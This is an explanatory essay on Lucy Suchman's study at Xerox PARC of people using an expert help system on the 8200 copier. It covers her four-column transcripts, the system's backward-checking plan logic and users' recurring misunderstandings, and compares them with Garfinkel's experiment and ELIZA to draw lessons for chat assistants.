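# What the machine could not see: Suchman's copier help-system study and today's chat assistants

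## The copier, its help system and how people were filmed using it

In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, filmed people trying to make photocopies with the help of a computer program. The program controlled a large office copier and displayed instructions on a screen, a few at a time, moving on when the user did something the copier could register. It was called an "expert help system", and its designers wanted it to fit its advice to what the user was doing at that moment. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) found that the program could detect only a small part of what people did, so a misunderstanding could go undetected by both the user and the program. She had submitted the study as a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley in 1984, and Xerox issued it as a report the next year. It came out as a book in 1987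 and became one of the most influential works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

The help system used a kind of artificial intelligence that stored expertise as hand-written rules, and few people would build one that way now. But the difficulty Suchman described applies to any machine that tries to do what a person wants, because it has to work from whatever evidence reaches it. This is as true of a chat assistant (a language-model system that people use by exchanging messages) as it was of a copier with sensors in its trays.

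### "Too complicated"

The study began with customers complaining to Xerox that its new copier, the 8200, was too complicated. The machine could feed originals automatically and copy on both sides of the paper, and Xerox marketed it as easy to use. Suchman (2007), in *Anthropology as ‘Brand’*, recalled a television advertisement that presented the green start button as all anyone needed to know. The complaint baffled the designers, since even an elaborate photocopier is fairly simple. Nobody who passed the complaint on could say what was complicated about the machine.

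Austin Henderson, a computer scientist, ran the project with Suchman. According to Henderson (2025), *Xerox Operability Project*, a man from Xerox's service organisation came to PARC in December 1980 with a challenge about putting a display on a copier. Suchman and Henderson decided they would learn more from watching people copy than from watching people try out prototypes. In January and February 1981 they observed people using 8200s at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute.

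Suchman estimates that she spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the machine. The complaint was justified, because people were visibly confused. Suchman was confused too. Standing beside the copier, she could tell that somebody was stuck but could not work out how they had got there, and she concluded that she would need videotape.

PARC therefore became an 8200 customer itself. The researchers put the machine in an office where they could close the door, and filmed people using it from March to May 1981. Visitors made appointments and brought their own copying jobs. They thought aloud or worked with a partner while observers stayed in the room.

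The project's best-known footage shows two eminent PARC researchers failing to make double-sided copies. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) identifies them as the computational linguist Ron Kaplan and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. They tried for an hour while single-sided copies piled up beside them, then gave up. John Seely Brown, then a PARC laboratory manager, showed the film to groups of Xerox executives in 1982 under the title "When User Hits Machine". One executive remarked that the two men must have come off the loading dock.

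The copiers in Suchman's videos already had the big green button, although a legend later arose that the videos led Xerox to invent it. She concluded that no improvement to the interface would remove the work a newcomer must do to make sense of an unfamiliar machine, and that the button hid this work from the people who bought copiers.

### The films of 1981 and the recordings of the help system

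None of this involved the expert help system. Henderson's chronology lists that as a separate project, an "expert coach" called Bluebonnet that Richard Fikes built in 1981–82. Suchman does not use the name, but she thanks Fikes in her acknowledgements, and the system in her transcripts matches the design in the Bluebonnet slides from Xerox PARC, in which the user only has to describe the original and the copies she wants. Suchman also separates the two studies in a footnote, where she describes the earlier one as concerned with "the same machine" but with written instructions instead of the help system. The recordings with the help system must date from between the start of Fikes's project and the 1984 dissertation.

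Later accounts tend to confuse the two. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, introduces expert help systems as Xerox's answer to its over-complicated machines, then presents the film of Newell as the celebrated case of an encounter with such a system going wrong. PARC did much the same when it tried to correct the button legend in UX Magazine's *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button*, which credits the video with exposing a copier that was supposed to "know" from its sensors and a built-in user model what people were trying to do. A popular retelling in Works in Progress moves the filming of PARC staff to 1983, which makes the two even easier to confuse. Even Suchman misremembered the dates in 2007, when she placed the release of the 8200 in the late 1980s, several years after she had filmed people using it.

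Newell and Kaplan had written instructions but no help system. The hour they lost is good evidence that a distinguished career in computing does not help much with an unfamiliar copier, but it is not evidence about whether a machine can work out what its user intends. All the evidence on that question comes from the later tapes, whose users are identified in the transcripts only as S1 and S2.

### How people keep understanding each other

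Suchman had trained in the close study of face-to-face conversation, and she used such conversation as her standard of comparison. Her central term is *mutual intelligibility*, the ability of participants to make sense of each other's actions well enough to continue. On her account, people produce it as they interact rather than starting out with it. They can do so because they constantly notice and fix small problems of hearing or understanding, which conversation analysts call *repair*.

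One of her examples, taken from the researchers Erickson and Shultz, is an interview between a college counsellor and a student. The counsellor reads out the finished courses on the student's record, then moves on to the current term's courses in much the same manner. When he asks "English 101?", the student's face changes, but the student doesn't nod or say "mhm". The counsellor adds that this is what the student has now, the student nods, and they carry on.

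The episode takes a few seconds, and both of them would probably forget it. The student had lost track of what the questions were about but didn't say so. The counsellor noticed because the student didn't nod when expected, and he fixed the problem in half a dozen words. To repair a misunderstanding like this, each person needs some way to tell how the other is interpreting the conversation. Ordinary talk provides so many ways to do this that people hardly notice using them.

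Instruction depends on it too. Suchman cites a study by Julie Burke, who compared instructors guiding an apprentice through the assembly of a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape and in writing. Burke found that whether the two could interact mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors who were present gave a bare description first and then watched to see whether it was enough. On the telephone they could not watch, so they listened for the apprentice to confirm an instruction or repeat it back. Instructors without any such feedback over-explained, apparently trying to prevent every problem they could not clear up later.

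The help system was meant to avoid this choice. It would be as portable as a printed manual, which can serve any number of strangers, but each instruction would respond to something the user had just done. This left open how the system would handle misunderstanding. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, the text of a talk she gave in 1986, links this problem to ELIZA, a 1960s program that held typed conversations. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, had observed that ELIZA worked by concealing its lack of understanding, and that a program could get the information it needed to correct itself only by letting its misunderstandings show.

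### First-time users, left alone

For the recordings with the help system, Suchman gave people copying tasks that she had seen cause trouble for new users in the real world, instead of having them bring their own jobs as they had in 1981. She then left them entirely to themselves. She described this as a sort of uncontrolled experimentation. She had set up the situation so that she could study certain problems, but she did not vary the conditions or sort what happened into categories chosen in advance.

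All the users were new to the system. The designers had meant it to explain itself to people with no introduction to the machine, so it was fair to test it on newcomers. Suchman also wanted beginners because their difficulties reveal a good deal of interpretive work that practised users do without showing it.

Suchman encouraged users to come in pairs but did not require it, and many did. Two people who share a job that either could do alone have to keep telling each other what they think an instruction means, what they have already done and why a particular step should come next, and the camera recorded this talk. The usual way to study someone's reasoning is to ask them to think aloud, which is unnatural for a person working alone, whereas two people at a copier talk anyway. People also talk to manage working together, so their talk is not a direct record of what each was thinking. Suchman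 acknowledges this and says that she deliberately left it aside to concentrate on what passed between the users and the machine.

Suchman filmed people rather than interviewing them afterwards because interviews depend on what people recollect, and she wanted to study the passing circumstances that people rely on in the moment and leave out of any later account. Examining the instructions for faults would not reveal these circumstances either. She borrows an example that the philosopher John Searle took from Elizabeth Anscombe, of a man who shops from a list. The list settles what should be in the bag at the end. It does not describe finding the right aisle or choosing between brands, so even a very careful study of it would not reveal how anyone shops. In the same way, examining copying instructions would not reveal how people make copies.

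The study's design limits what it can show. Suchman does not say how many sessions she recorded. Her published excerpts carry eight different tape numbers, but in two instances the same dialogue appears under two different numbers, so the excerpts may come from as few as six recordings. They cannot provide a failure rate, and one would be misleading anyway because she picked the tasks for their difficulty. There was no comparison group with printed instructions or a human helper, so the tapes cannot show how the help system compared with either. They also don't follow anyone long enough to show how quickly the troubles fade with practice. Suchman later remarked in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021) that video captures routines people could never describe, but its tight frame leaves out much of the surrounding context.

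The tapes can show how a particular misunderstanding came about and why nothing corrected it. A handful of well-documented cases is enough for that, provided the record shows what information the user and the machine each had at each moment. A copier also suits the study because it can do only a few things, which limits what its user can want from it, and because it partly enforces the order of the steps. Inferring someone's purpose from a few traces ought to be as easy there as anywhere. Other researchers could also replay the tapes and dispute Suchman's reading of them, which they could not do with an ethnographer's notebook.

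### The four-column framework

Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns to show what information was available to the user and to the machine. Time runs down the page, with the user's two columns on the left and the machine's two on the right. The table below shows one moment from a session in which two people want to copy from a bound journal and must first raise the document handler, the unit that covers the copier's glass.

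| Column | What it holds | At this moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User's actions not available to the machine | Talk, reading aloud, pointing, glances, unsuccessful attempts | One user reads out the instruction about a latch and points to it; the other struggles with it; they look at the picture and realise that the whole unit lifts |
| 2. User's actions available to the machine | Whatever changes the state of the copier or its screen | The document handler goes up |
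| 3. Machine's effects available to the user | New displays, the start of printing, finished copies | The next display appears |
| 4. Rationale | What the design takes this point in the job to be | Instructions for placing the document and closing its cover |

The second and third columns are the interface, the part that both user and machine had access to. Suchman compared the columns on either side of it, the first and the fourth. When these agreed, as they do in this example, user and machine could proceed as though they understood each other. She could also point to the line of the transcript where they diverged.

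The first column is by far the fullest, and it contained most of what let Suchman follow the users' purposes. She relied above all on their talk, and then on watching what they did with their hands and eyes. The help system had only the second column. She compares this to looking at the user's behaviour through a key-hole. The program matched each trace of that behaviour against its plan, the step-by-step procedure it had selected for the job, by checking which of the required conditions the copier now met.

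The copier detected documents going into and out of its trays, its covers opening and closing, and the options that users selected on the screen. This is a wider range of actions than Suchman's own illustration suggests, which describes a design that assumes that "button x", pushed at a given point, must mean that the user is doing y. Even the start "button" was an option on the screen, which is why one user searched the body of the machine for it until her partner pointed at the display.

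The copier had a fair number of sensors. The problem was which facts they captured, although the simplified version suggests that a few more sensors would have solved it. A closed document cover was a detectable state, meaning a condition that the copier's sensors or screen could register, but the presence of a document on the glass under it was not. The copier also could not read what was printed on a page, so it could deliver a set of copies in the wrong order and record the job as completed. It registered nothing the users said about these problems, even when they told each other plainly that something had gone wrong.

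Users, like the machine, had incomplete information, because they could not see the fourth column. A new display gave them the next instruction but did not show what had triggered it or how the program now interpreted their actions. They had to guess both from the wording, the pictures and their experience of other copiers and other people.

Suchman uses *situation* to mean all the resources someone has for conveying what their own actions mean and for interpreting the actions of others. The user's situation consisted of her expectations about copiers and whatever she found out as she went along. The machine's situation, if it can be said to have one, consisted of a plan that a designer had written in advance and sensors that reported some changes in the copier. With this asymmetric access, each had evidence about what was going on that the other lacked, so neither could fully check the other's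 understanding. Users could revise their guesses when the copier did something odd. The program could respond to a change in the copier's state, but users could not explain anything to it.

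## How the help system guessed the user's plan

Before it gave any instructions, the help system put a form on the copier's screen. The form asked whether the original was bound, whether to copy both sides of each sheet, whether the paper was standard size and thickness, and roughly how many images there were. It also asked how many copies the user wanted, and whether she wanted them stapled, two-sided or reduced. A line at the bottom estimated how long the job would take. When she selected "Proceed", her answers became the job specification. She could come back and change them, but had no other way to tell the program what she was trying to do.

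Fikes, the system's designer, complained in the slides for a talk, *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (1983), that the 8200's ordinary control panel required users to know the copier and answer confusing questions about bound originals. His form avoided these questions, and the system used a set of rules to work out the copying procedure from the user's answers. If the original was bound and the user could not take it apart, its pages had to go on the glass one at a time. Ordinary loose sheets could go into the document handler, which fed them through automatically.

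The help system used the same answers to select a plan. The 8200 could not make two-sided copies straight from a book, so a user who wanted them got a plan in two stages. She would first copy the book page by page on the glass to make a loose set of single-sided pages, called the master. Then she would feed the master through the document handler to make the two-sided copies.

In her 1986 talk, Suchman explained that the user's answers identify a goal, the goal calls up a plan, and the program uses that plan as a template for locating whatever the user does next. She called this plan recognition, a slightly generous term because the program took the plan from the form rather than from anything the user did at the machine. It assumed that the user was carrying out that plan, so her actions could show how far she had got but could never count as evidence that she was doing something else.

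The designers understood that people adapt procedures as they work. Fikes and Henderson (1980), in *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work*, had argued that carrying out an office procedure is different in kind from a computer's "execution" of one, because people have to work out what to do in the particular situation. In his slides, Fikes also points out that people revise a copying job when they learn that the machine can staple, that two-sided copies take longer, or that the machine cannot handle some combination. The form therefore gave time estimates and suggested changes, but it helped people settle what they wanted before they started. It did not allow for a job's description going out of date once the user had done half the job.

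### From the last step backwards

Suchman reproduces the procedure Fikes specified to the program for copying a bound document. It covers the first stage of the plan, up to printing a page. Here it is in plain words.

| Step | What the program does | What it requires, and where it goes if the requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the copier's control panel for the job | |
| 2 | Tells the user to release the latch and raise the document handler | |
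| 3 | Tells the user to place the original face down on the glass and slide the document cover over it | |
| 4 | Makes the copier ready | |
| 5 | Tells the user to press Start | Panel set (otherwise step 1); handler raised (otherwise step 2); document cover closed (otherwise step 3); copier ready (otherwise step 4) |
| 6 | Completes the printing | Copier printing (otherwise step 5) |

The program began at step 6 of this list, rather than at the top, and checked whether the copier was printing. If not, it went back to step 5 and checked the four requirements there. When it found one that the copier did not meet, it went to the step listed for that requirement and displayed the instruction. Each display ended with an action the copier could detect, and when the user took that action, the program began again from step 6.

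Suppose the panel is set and the handler is down. The copier is not printing, so the program checks the requirements of step 5, finds that the handler is not raised, and shows the instruction from step 2. The user raises the handler. The program starts over, finds the handler raised but the document cover open, and shows step 3. She puts her journal on the glass and closes the cover. All the requirements of step 5 are now met, so the screen offers Start. The instructions appear in a sensible order because each of her actions changes what the next check finds.

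Fikes had developed the method a decade earlier for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. Robots often fail to carry out a planned step, and sometimes a step turns out to be unnecessary. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX1, a program that handled both cases. After each action, it checked whether the goal had been met, then whether the conditions for the last step held, and so on back through the plan. In the paper's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together. If two of them are already touching, the program skips the step that would push them together. If the robot bumps into an unexpected box, the program has it try the trip again.

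*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) explains that a monitor that only moved forwards would miss these chances. It adds that the robot project's own monitor took the robot's sensor reports as given and did not gather more data when it could not tell whether a condition held. The copier program's method and some of its vocabulary came from that project. A comment in the source code (Xerox PARC, 1983) defines success as achieving the plan's "goal kernel", and the robot project used *kernel* for the facts that must be true for the rest of a plan to work.

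Shakey's goal was a logical formula that stayed fixed while the robot worked, but the copier's user had her own idea of the job, which could change without the program registering it. Shakey's monitor also called for a new plan when nothing in the current one matched the robot's surroundings. On the copier, every unmet requirement pointed to an earlier step, so the program always had an instruction to give and could never detect that it had the wrong plan.

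### One pair and one journal

Suchman's excerpts I to IV, which she calls Sequences, all come from the same tape. In each, the same two people use the same program to make two-sided copies of the same journal, so the users' abilities can hardly explain why some excerpts go well and others go badly.

Sequence I is the episode with the latch. Each instruction appears when the pair need it, and they reach Start. This is largely thanks to S1, who reads from the screen while S2 works the machine. S1 reads out part of an instruction, checks what S2 is doing, and then reads the next part or repeats the same one. When S2 struggles with the latch, S1 repeats that it lifts up and to the left. When S2 pauses over the glass, S1 offers to read the instruction again and learns that S2 is trying to work out what a registration guide is. S2 decides it must be "this line thingy here". S1 looks over her shoulder,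 agrees, and reads the whole instruction again.

Suchman remarks in a footnote that S1 is skilfully completing what the design attempts, because she fits the instructions to what S2 is doing, several times within a single display. S1 could tell when S2 was stuck and on what. In the same few minutes, the program detected two facts relevant to the plan, that the handler had gone up and that the cover had closed, and it would have detected the same two if the user had had no difficulty.

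In the afterword to her talk, Suchman argues that people have to improvise even when everything goes as planned, because no plan can fully specify how to carry it out. She is replying to a common misreading of her work, that people improvise only when a plan breaks down. Nothing in Sequence I departed from the plan, for example, but the pair still had to find out which part of the copier lifts and which line on the glass the instruction meant.

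In Sequence II the pair have discovered that the journal's pages are larger than standard paper. They go back to the form, select a reduction and proceed, leaving the journal on the glass with the cover closed. S2 says that a little Start box will come up in a minute because it did in the past, and the box appears.

This case shows the method at its best. In Sequence I, the system offered Start only after the instructions to raise the handler, place the journal and close the cover. This time it skips those instructions. It goes back to step 1 to set the control panel for the changed job, finds the handler already up and the cover closed, and offers Start. S2's prediction comes true, although it rests on an occasion when the system behaved differently. Suchman points out that people expect such adjustments from one another and hardly notice them, and the pair do not notice this one.

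The program did this without any record that they had placed a document on the glass. It could not sense one there either, so it would still have offered Start if they had removed the journal and closed the cover again.

### "Maybe it'll think we're done"

By Sequence III, the pair have finished the master and used it to make two-sided copies, but the pages are in the wrong order. They decide to try again. They still see this as the job they first described, two-sided copies of a bound journal, so they leave the form unchanged and wait for the Start instruction. Instead, the machine displays the instruction to raise the document handler.

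The program had checked its requirements as before. The copier was not printing and the panel was set, but the handler was down. The pair had finished the first stage of the plan, which ends with an instruction to lower the handler so that the user can feed the master through. The program required the handler to be raised before it would count the user as having made progress, so it went back to step 2.

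S2 tells her partner that they have made their bound copies, and that she thinks the system will carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that". But they next wanted two-sided copies of the unbound master, and the form still described the original as bound. Suchman's explanation is that any stated intent is part of larger purposes and contains smaller ones. The pair's answers correctly described their overall purpose but not the step they had reached.

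Suchman slightly overstates the case when she says that the system had no record of the users' earlier actions. Fikes's slides list 93 fields for the state of the machine and four for progress through a plan, including one for whether the user had copied a first page. But none of these fields kept the program from starting again with the journal. The copier could also detect a document in the handler's feeder, but no requirement in this part of the plan referred to it, so a finished master lying there would have made no difference.

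Sequence IV begins with eight seconds of silence, which the pair take to mean that the system is not going to proceed. S1 wonders whether they should change the task description. They return to the form, decide not to change it, select "Proceed" with the same answers, and arrive at the same instruction. S2 asks how they can skip it. S1 suggests lifting the handler and putting it down again: "Maybe it'll think we're done."

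She lifts it, and the display changes to the instruction for placing a document. Satisfied that they have done what they were supposed to do, she lowers it, and the display goes back to the instruction to raise it. "It did something", she says, laughing.

S1 understood the machine rather well. She had guessed that it responded to the position of its parts, whatever the reason for moving them, and that she could supply the evidence it needed without doing the work. Suchman agrees that the trick failed only because S1 carried it out wrongly. Step 5 required the handler to be up while the document cover under it was closed. The cover must have been open, because otherwise lifting the handler would have been enough to bring up Start. If S1 had left the handler up and closed the cover, the program would have responded as if a document were in place.

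The pair could quite easily have fooled the program about one step, but this might not have got them their copies, because they would still have been in the wrong part of the plan. In Fikes's full twelve-step listing of the procedure, pressing Start at this point copies whatever is on the glass, and the program then prompts the user to supply the next page or lower the handler. The pair would have had to produce a dummy master of at least one page before the program moved on to the second stage.

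S1 notices from the screen that the system is "still telling us we need to do a bound document", which they have already done, and proposes going back to the beginning to erase that answer. They return to the form and select "No" for whether the document is bound. "Not anymore", says S2. The program now selects the plan for an unbound original. The users have to make this repair entirely by themselves, by discovering how the program has classified their job and then redescribing it in terms that will lead to the right instructions.

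### When the copier's state was enough

Suchman calls the system's insensitivity to actual circumstances both its central resource and its fundamental problem. As a resource, it let users do steps out of order or before the instruction appeared, which a printed manual cannot adjust to. Fikes lists this among the system's features in *Bluebonnet*, a one-page summary. In notes for his 1983 talk, he adds that this way of representing plans allowed flexible monitoring without requiring the designer to work out every situation that might arise after each step. The designer had only to say what must be true before the next step made sense, not how it had become true or who had made it so.

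This works as long as every history that leads to a given state calls for the same next instruction. That was true in Sequence II, where the user needed to press Start once the handler was up, the cover closed and the form filled in, whether they had just put the journal there or had left it there from the previous attempt. In Sequence III, different histories called for different instructions. The handler can be down and the form set to "bound" and "two-sided" both for a newcomer with a journal to copy and for a pair who have just finished their master. The newcomer should raise the handler, but the pair should leave it down and put the master in it. The program gave both the instruction to raise the handler because it had no way to tell them apart.

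A person standing beside the copier would not have had this difficulty, because the pair said aloud that they had already made their master. The human partner in Sequence I used this kind of evidence throughout. She had watched S2 reach that point, so she did not need to infer S2's situation from the position of a handler alone.

A copier's user does most of her work where no keyboard records it. Some other programs of the period could detect much more of what their users did. Suchman discusses WEST, a coach for a computer game that taught arithmetic, which Burton and Brown described in 1979. Students entered every move at the keyboard, and the computer kept the board and the history of moves. WEST could therefore compare each turn with what an expert would have played from the same position, and collect evidence over several turns before offering advice. Even so, identifying a student's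 problems from her behaviour proved considerably harder than WEST's designers had expected.

Fikes could have added a field to record that a master was finished, and had the program skip the first stage whenever that field was set. This would have solved the problem for the pair in Sequence III, but it would have failed the next person who finished with one journal, picked up another and pressed "Proceed" without changing the form. The program would have shown her instructions for feeding in a master she had not yet made. The record would be accurate in both cases, but it would not include which document the person means to copy now, and she may see no reason to mention it.

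The program could have asked users whether they had completed each instruction. Suchman describes an earlier system that did this, Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH at the Stanford Research Institute. An apprentice using NOAH could say yes, ask for more detail, ask why the task was necessary, or report that it was impossible. S1 could have said yes when told to make a master. But NOAH treated a yes as confirmation that the apprentice had understood the instruction and carried it out correctly, and beginners who have misunderstood an instruction often say yes.

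## When users closed the wrong cover

In Suchman's excerpts, three pairs of users got stuck at the same instruction. They had raised the document handler and laid their original on the glass. The next step on the display was to slide the document cover left over the original until the cover latched. This cover was a separate part inside the unit they had just lifted, but all three pairs thought "document cover" meant the whole unit, so they closed that.

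The guess was reasonable, since on most copiers the lid is what closes over a document. The unit also had two names. The instruction for raising it called it the "RDH", short for Recirculating Document Handler, but its latch was labeled "Bound Document Aid", which is Suchman's name for the whole unit. One pair tugged at the belt that feeds documents through before they settled on the unit itself. The display gave them a reason to close the cover, which was to shield their eyes from the copier's lights, but they wanted to know which part the cover was.

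Closing the handler undid the previous step, so the program checked backward and displayed the instruction to raise it. When users raised it, the instruction about the document cover returned. Users who still misread that instruction would close the handler again, and this loop could repeat indefinitely.

The pair copying the journal made this mistake too. They seem to reach Start without much trouble in Sequence I, but the excerpt has a gap in the middle, where Suchman notes that they first mislocated the cover and then found it. Sequence XIV, from the same tape, shows the mistake.

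### "I just banged it down"

The journal pair have doubts before they act. S2 reads out the instruction, looks at the diagram and asks whether the cover is "this", meaning the whole unit. S1 starts to close it, then hesitates because the instruction said left. They consult the extra help on the screen, which repeats that the cover slides firmly to the left. They close the unit anyway, and the display changes. S1 concludes that they must have done it. S2 objects that she didn't slide anything firmly to the left: "I just banged it down." She laughs, S1 says okay, and they carry on.

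So the pair had good evidence of their mistake and even said it aloud, but they gave more weight to the new display. Suchman attributes this to how people listen in conversation. They expect whatever follows a question or request to be a response to it, and they work hard to hear it as one. In an example she takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, one person asks "Are you coming?" and the other replies "I gotta work". The reply doesn't mention coming, but anyone can tell it means no.

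Users brought three expectations to the copier. When a new instruction appeared, they assumed their last action had been right. When nothing happened, they assumed the action was incomplete. When the same instruction reappeared, they took it to mean either that they should repeat the action or that they had done it wrong and should fix it.

The first expectation usually served them well, because the program held back each new instruction until the copier met some requirement. It failed here partly through bad luck. Suchman points out that closing the handler was the only wrong action at that stage that would have produced any response. If the users had kept tugging at the feeder belt, the display would have stayed the same, giving them a reason to look for another part.

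### What a silence meant

Silence can be informative in conversation. Suchman quotes a patient who asks a doctor whether chemotherapy will have any lasting effects on having children. The doctor says nothing for 2.2 seconds. The patient then asks, "It will?" and the doctor says, "I'm afraid so."

Users treated the copier's pauses in much the same way, often correctly. In Sequence XV, the instruction is to remove the copies from the output tray, but the users take their originals out of the document handler. After fifteen seconds without a new display, they look at the instruction again, turn to the other side of the machine and find the output tray. They were right to infer that they hadn't yet done what the instruction required, even though the program was only waiting for a change it could detect and would have waited just as long if they had walked away.

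In the loop, the same inference misled users. In Sequence XXIII, a second pair reread the instruction to raise the handler and decide they have done everything in it. "Okay, are we ready?" asks S1. When nothing happens, she says, "Oh, it's supposed to do it by itself." This makes sense, because if the users have nothing left to do, it must be the copier's turn. Still nothing happens, so they go back to the instruction to look for something they did wrong.

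The users needed to raise the handler again, because they had lowered it when they thought they were closing the cover. But they remembered raising it earlier, so they looked for a fault in how they had done it.

### Do it again, or fix it

A repeated instruction on the copier sometimes meant "do it again", as when users made a master from a journal and had to repeat the same steps for every page. In conversation, a repeated request more often means that the first attempt went wrong. In the loop, the instruction returned because the users had undone a step without realising it, so neither meaning applied.

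Suchman finds no real equivalent of this between people. Her closest example is a bad telephone line, where both people keep saying "hello" and neither can tell whether the other is answering or still trying to get an answer. One of them usually ends the confusion by asking "Can you hear me?", which can only be a question. The copier's users had nothing like that to try. People also tend to rephrase a request when they see that someone has misunderstood it, but the copier displayed the same words each time.

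In Sequence XXIV the second pair are still looking at the instruction to release the handler. S1 asks, "But why does it want it to release it?" She then reads on the screen that releasing it lets the user place a bound document on the glass, and concludes that "we don't have that on the glass like it's supposed to be."

The display gave this reason to every user who reached that step, but S1 took it as a comment on the position of her own document. Her theory explained why the instruction kept coming back and suggested that she could stop it by adjusting the document. As Suchman notes, this credits the system with far more sensitivity than it had. It would have had to detect how the document lay on the glass and recognise that something was wrong, but it could not even detect whether a document was there.

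S1 had some reason to think so. Near the start of the same tape, she reads that she needs the Bound Document Aid and begins to ask "Where is—" when the display changes to a picture of it. "Oh, here it is", she says. The change was timed to the mechanism that set the copier's control panel, and it would have come at the same moment if she had said nothing. The coincidence may have made the copier seem more perceptive, but Suchman, who mentions it, does not connect it with the later theory about the document.

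### "We did that"

The third pair realise sooner that they have seen the instruction before. They close the handler, say "Okay, here we go", turn to the screen and begin reading about the latch, then say "Oh, we already did that." Seven seconds later, one asks what they do now. They go through the instruction piece by piece, and after each piece one of them says "We did that."

This was true, and it would have been useful to a human helper, who could have replied that they had closed it again afterwards. Suchman observes that people who hear a request repeated usually first say that they have already done it, and do it again only if saying so isn't enough. Telling the copier never worked, because the program could register only what users did to the machine. Suchman regards learning this as part of becoming proficient with it. The program also took no account of the users' seven-second hesitation,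 and a chat assistant may not know how long its user has hesitated either.

They next try the option "Change task description", which takes them back to the form where they first described the job. This seems to surprise them. Suchman thinks they wanted some kind of next instruction and didn't intend to change the job. S2 sees the form and says, "Oh, we already did", but S1 wonders whether they have to fill it in again for the next page. S2 looks around the machine, laughs, says she doesn't know, and selects "Help".

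The Help display prompts the users to select the question they would like help with, meaning one of the questions on the form. The designers assumed that anyone who asked for help at this point was having trouble with the form. But the users needed to know why they had ended up there and, before that, why the instruction to raise the handler kept returning. Already mistaken about the cover, they now wrongly conclude that they still have to answer the form. S2 protests that they did all that, and S1 replies, "Well, maybe not for this page."

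The form could encourage this theory because the screen looks the same whether users have gone back to a step or moved on to repeating it. Users could tell the difference only if they already knew how the procedure was supposed to go, which is what they were using the help system to learn.

### Looking again

The journal pair got past the problem by following the instruction on the screen, even though they were sure they had already done so. "Do it again", says one of them in Sequence XXII. S1 raises the handler and the display changes. They read the instruction to place the original on the glass and agree that they have done that. They start on the instruction about the document cover, and one of them says "Wait a minute." They look at the glass and ask whether that is what the instruction means. S2 reads out again that the cover slides firmly to the left, and this time S1 finds the cover.

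S2 says, "Oh, Jean, good girl!" They close the cover, get the Start instruction and work out what went wrong. S1 says, "We don't have to close this big thing".

Nothing on the screen was new to them. Suchman says that redoing an action often uncovers a misunderstanding because people see the same things differently the second time. The second pair eventually resolved their misunderstanding in a similar way. Reading the cover instruction yet again, S2 noticed the word "slide", looked for something that could slide, and found the cover. She laughed and called it hilarious.

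Suchman mainly argues that the copier failed because its program could detect so little of what users did. The loop only partly supports this, because the program could detect the crucial mistake. It had a record of which instruction was on the screen and could sense that the handler had just come down. A designer who had watched these tapes could have added a rule for this case, with a display explaining that the handler should stay up and that the cover was the smaller part inside it. That would probably have got all three pairs out of the loop. But the program could not detect what users thought "document cover" meant, so the designer would have had to foresee this confusion and each later one.

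### Advice from random numbers

The users' readiness to find a reason behind each display was not unique to copiers. Suchman compares it to an experiment that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published in 1967. Ten students took part, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. Each discussed a personal problem over an intercom with an unseen adviser who would answer only yes or no. The students believed he was a counsellor, but ReviseSociology's *Ethnomethodology social order as fiction* (2024) explains that he was not, and that a table of random numbers had determined the order of his answers in advance, half of them yes and half no.

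One student, who was Jewish and had a Catholic girlfriend, asked about his parents' reaction and the problems that marriage and children might bring. He found the answers helpful and sensible even though some contradicted others. Another asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study. The counsellor replied only "My answer is no", but the student reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.

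When the counsellor contradicted himself, the students supposed that he had learned more in the meantime and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. Some reinterpreted an earlier answer, or decided that their own question had meant something slightly different. Garfinkel called this the *documentary method of interpretation*. People treat what they see and hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, such as a person's intention, and then use that pattern to interpret what they see and hear. S1 did this at the copier. When the instruction reappeared, she took it as evidence that the document was badly placed, and then interpreted the rest of the display on that assumption.

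The comparison is a little unfair to her, because Garfinkel's answers had no connection with the questions. The copier's displays did depend on what users did, so she was right to look for a reason behind them. She went wrong by choosing a reason that would have made sense from a person who could see the glass. She could also find out that she was wrong, because the copier would not start, whereas a student in the counselling session had no way to know that he had misread a random "no".

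### ELIZA and the boats

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA kept conversations going in the same way. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, took the sentence apart by a rule attached to that word, and assembled a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, he can ask how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. This method works equally well for any other words after "I am". When the program found no keyword, it made a remark without content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

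The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum explains in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that he chose this role because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Suchman adds that brevity encourages this, because people assume they should be able to work out the meaning of an unexplained remark for themselves.

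Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* repeats Weizenbaum's recollection that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation with ELIZA in private. Such stories have made ELIZA famous as a chatbot, but Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret each other.

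Garfinkel worked with ELIZA and a related program called LYRIC from 1967 to 1969, according to *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023). He thought the programs succeeded by exploiting the ordinary ways people make sense of each other, whereas AI researchers tended to treat users who found such programs human-like as mistaken, even deluded. *Machine Down* reports that he wrote scripts he could deliberately disrupt, and that he was pleased when the message "Machine Down" appeared, because a breakdown showed how much the human had been contributing. Suchman did not have to arrange the breakdowns she studied at the copier.

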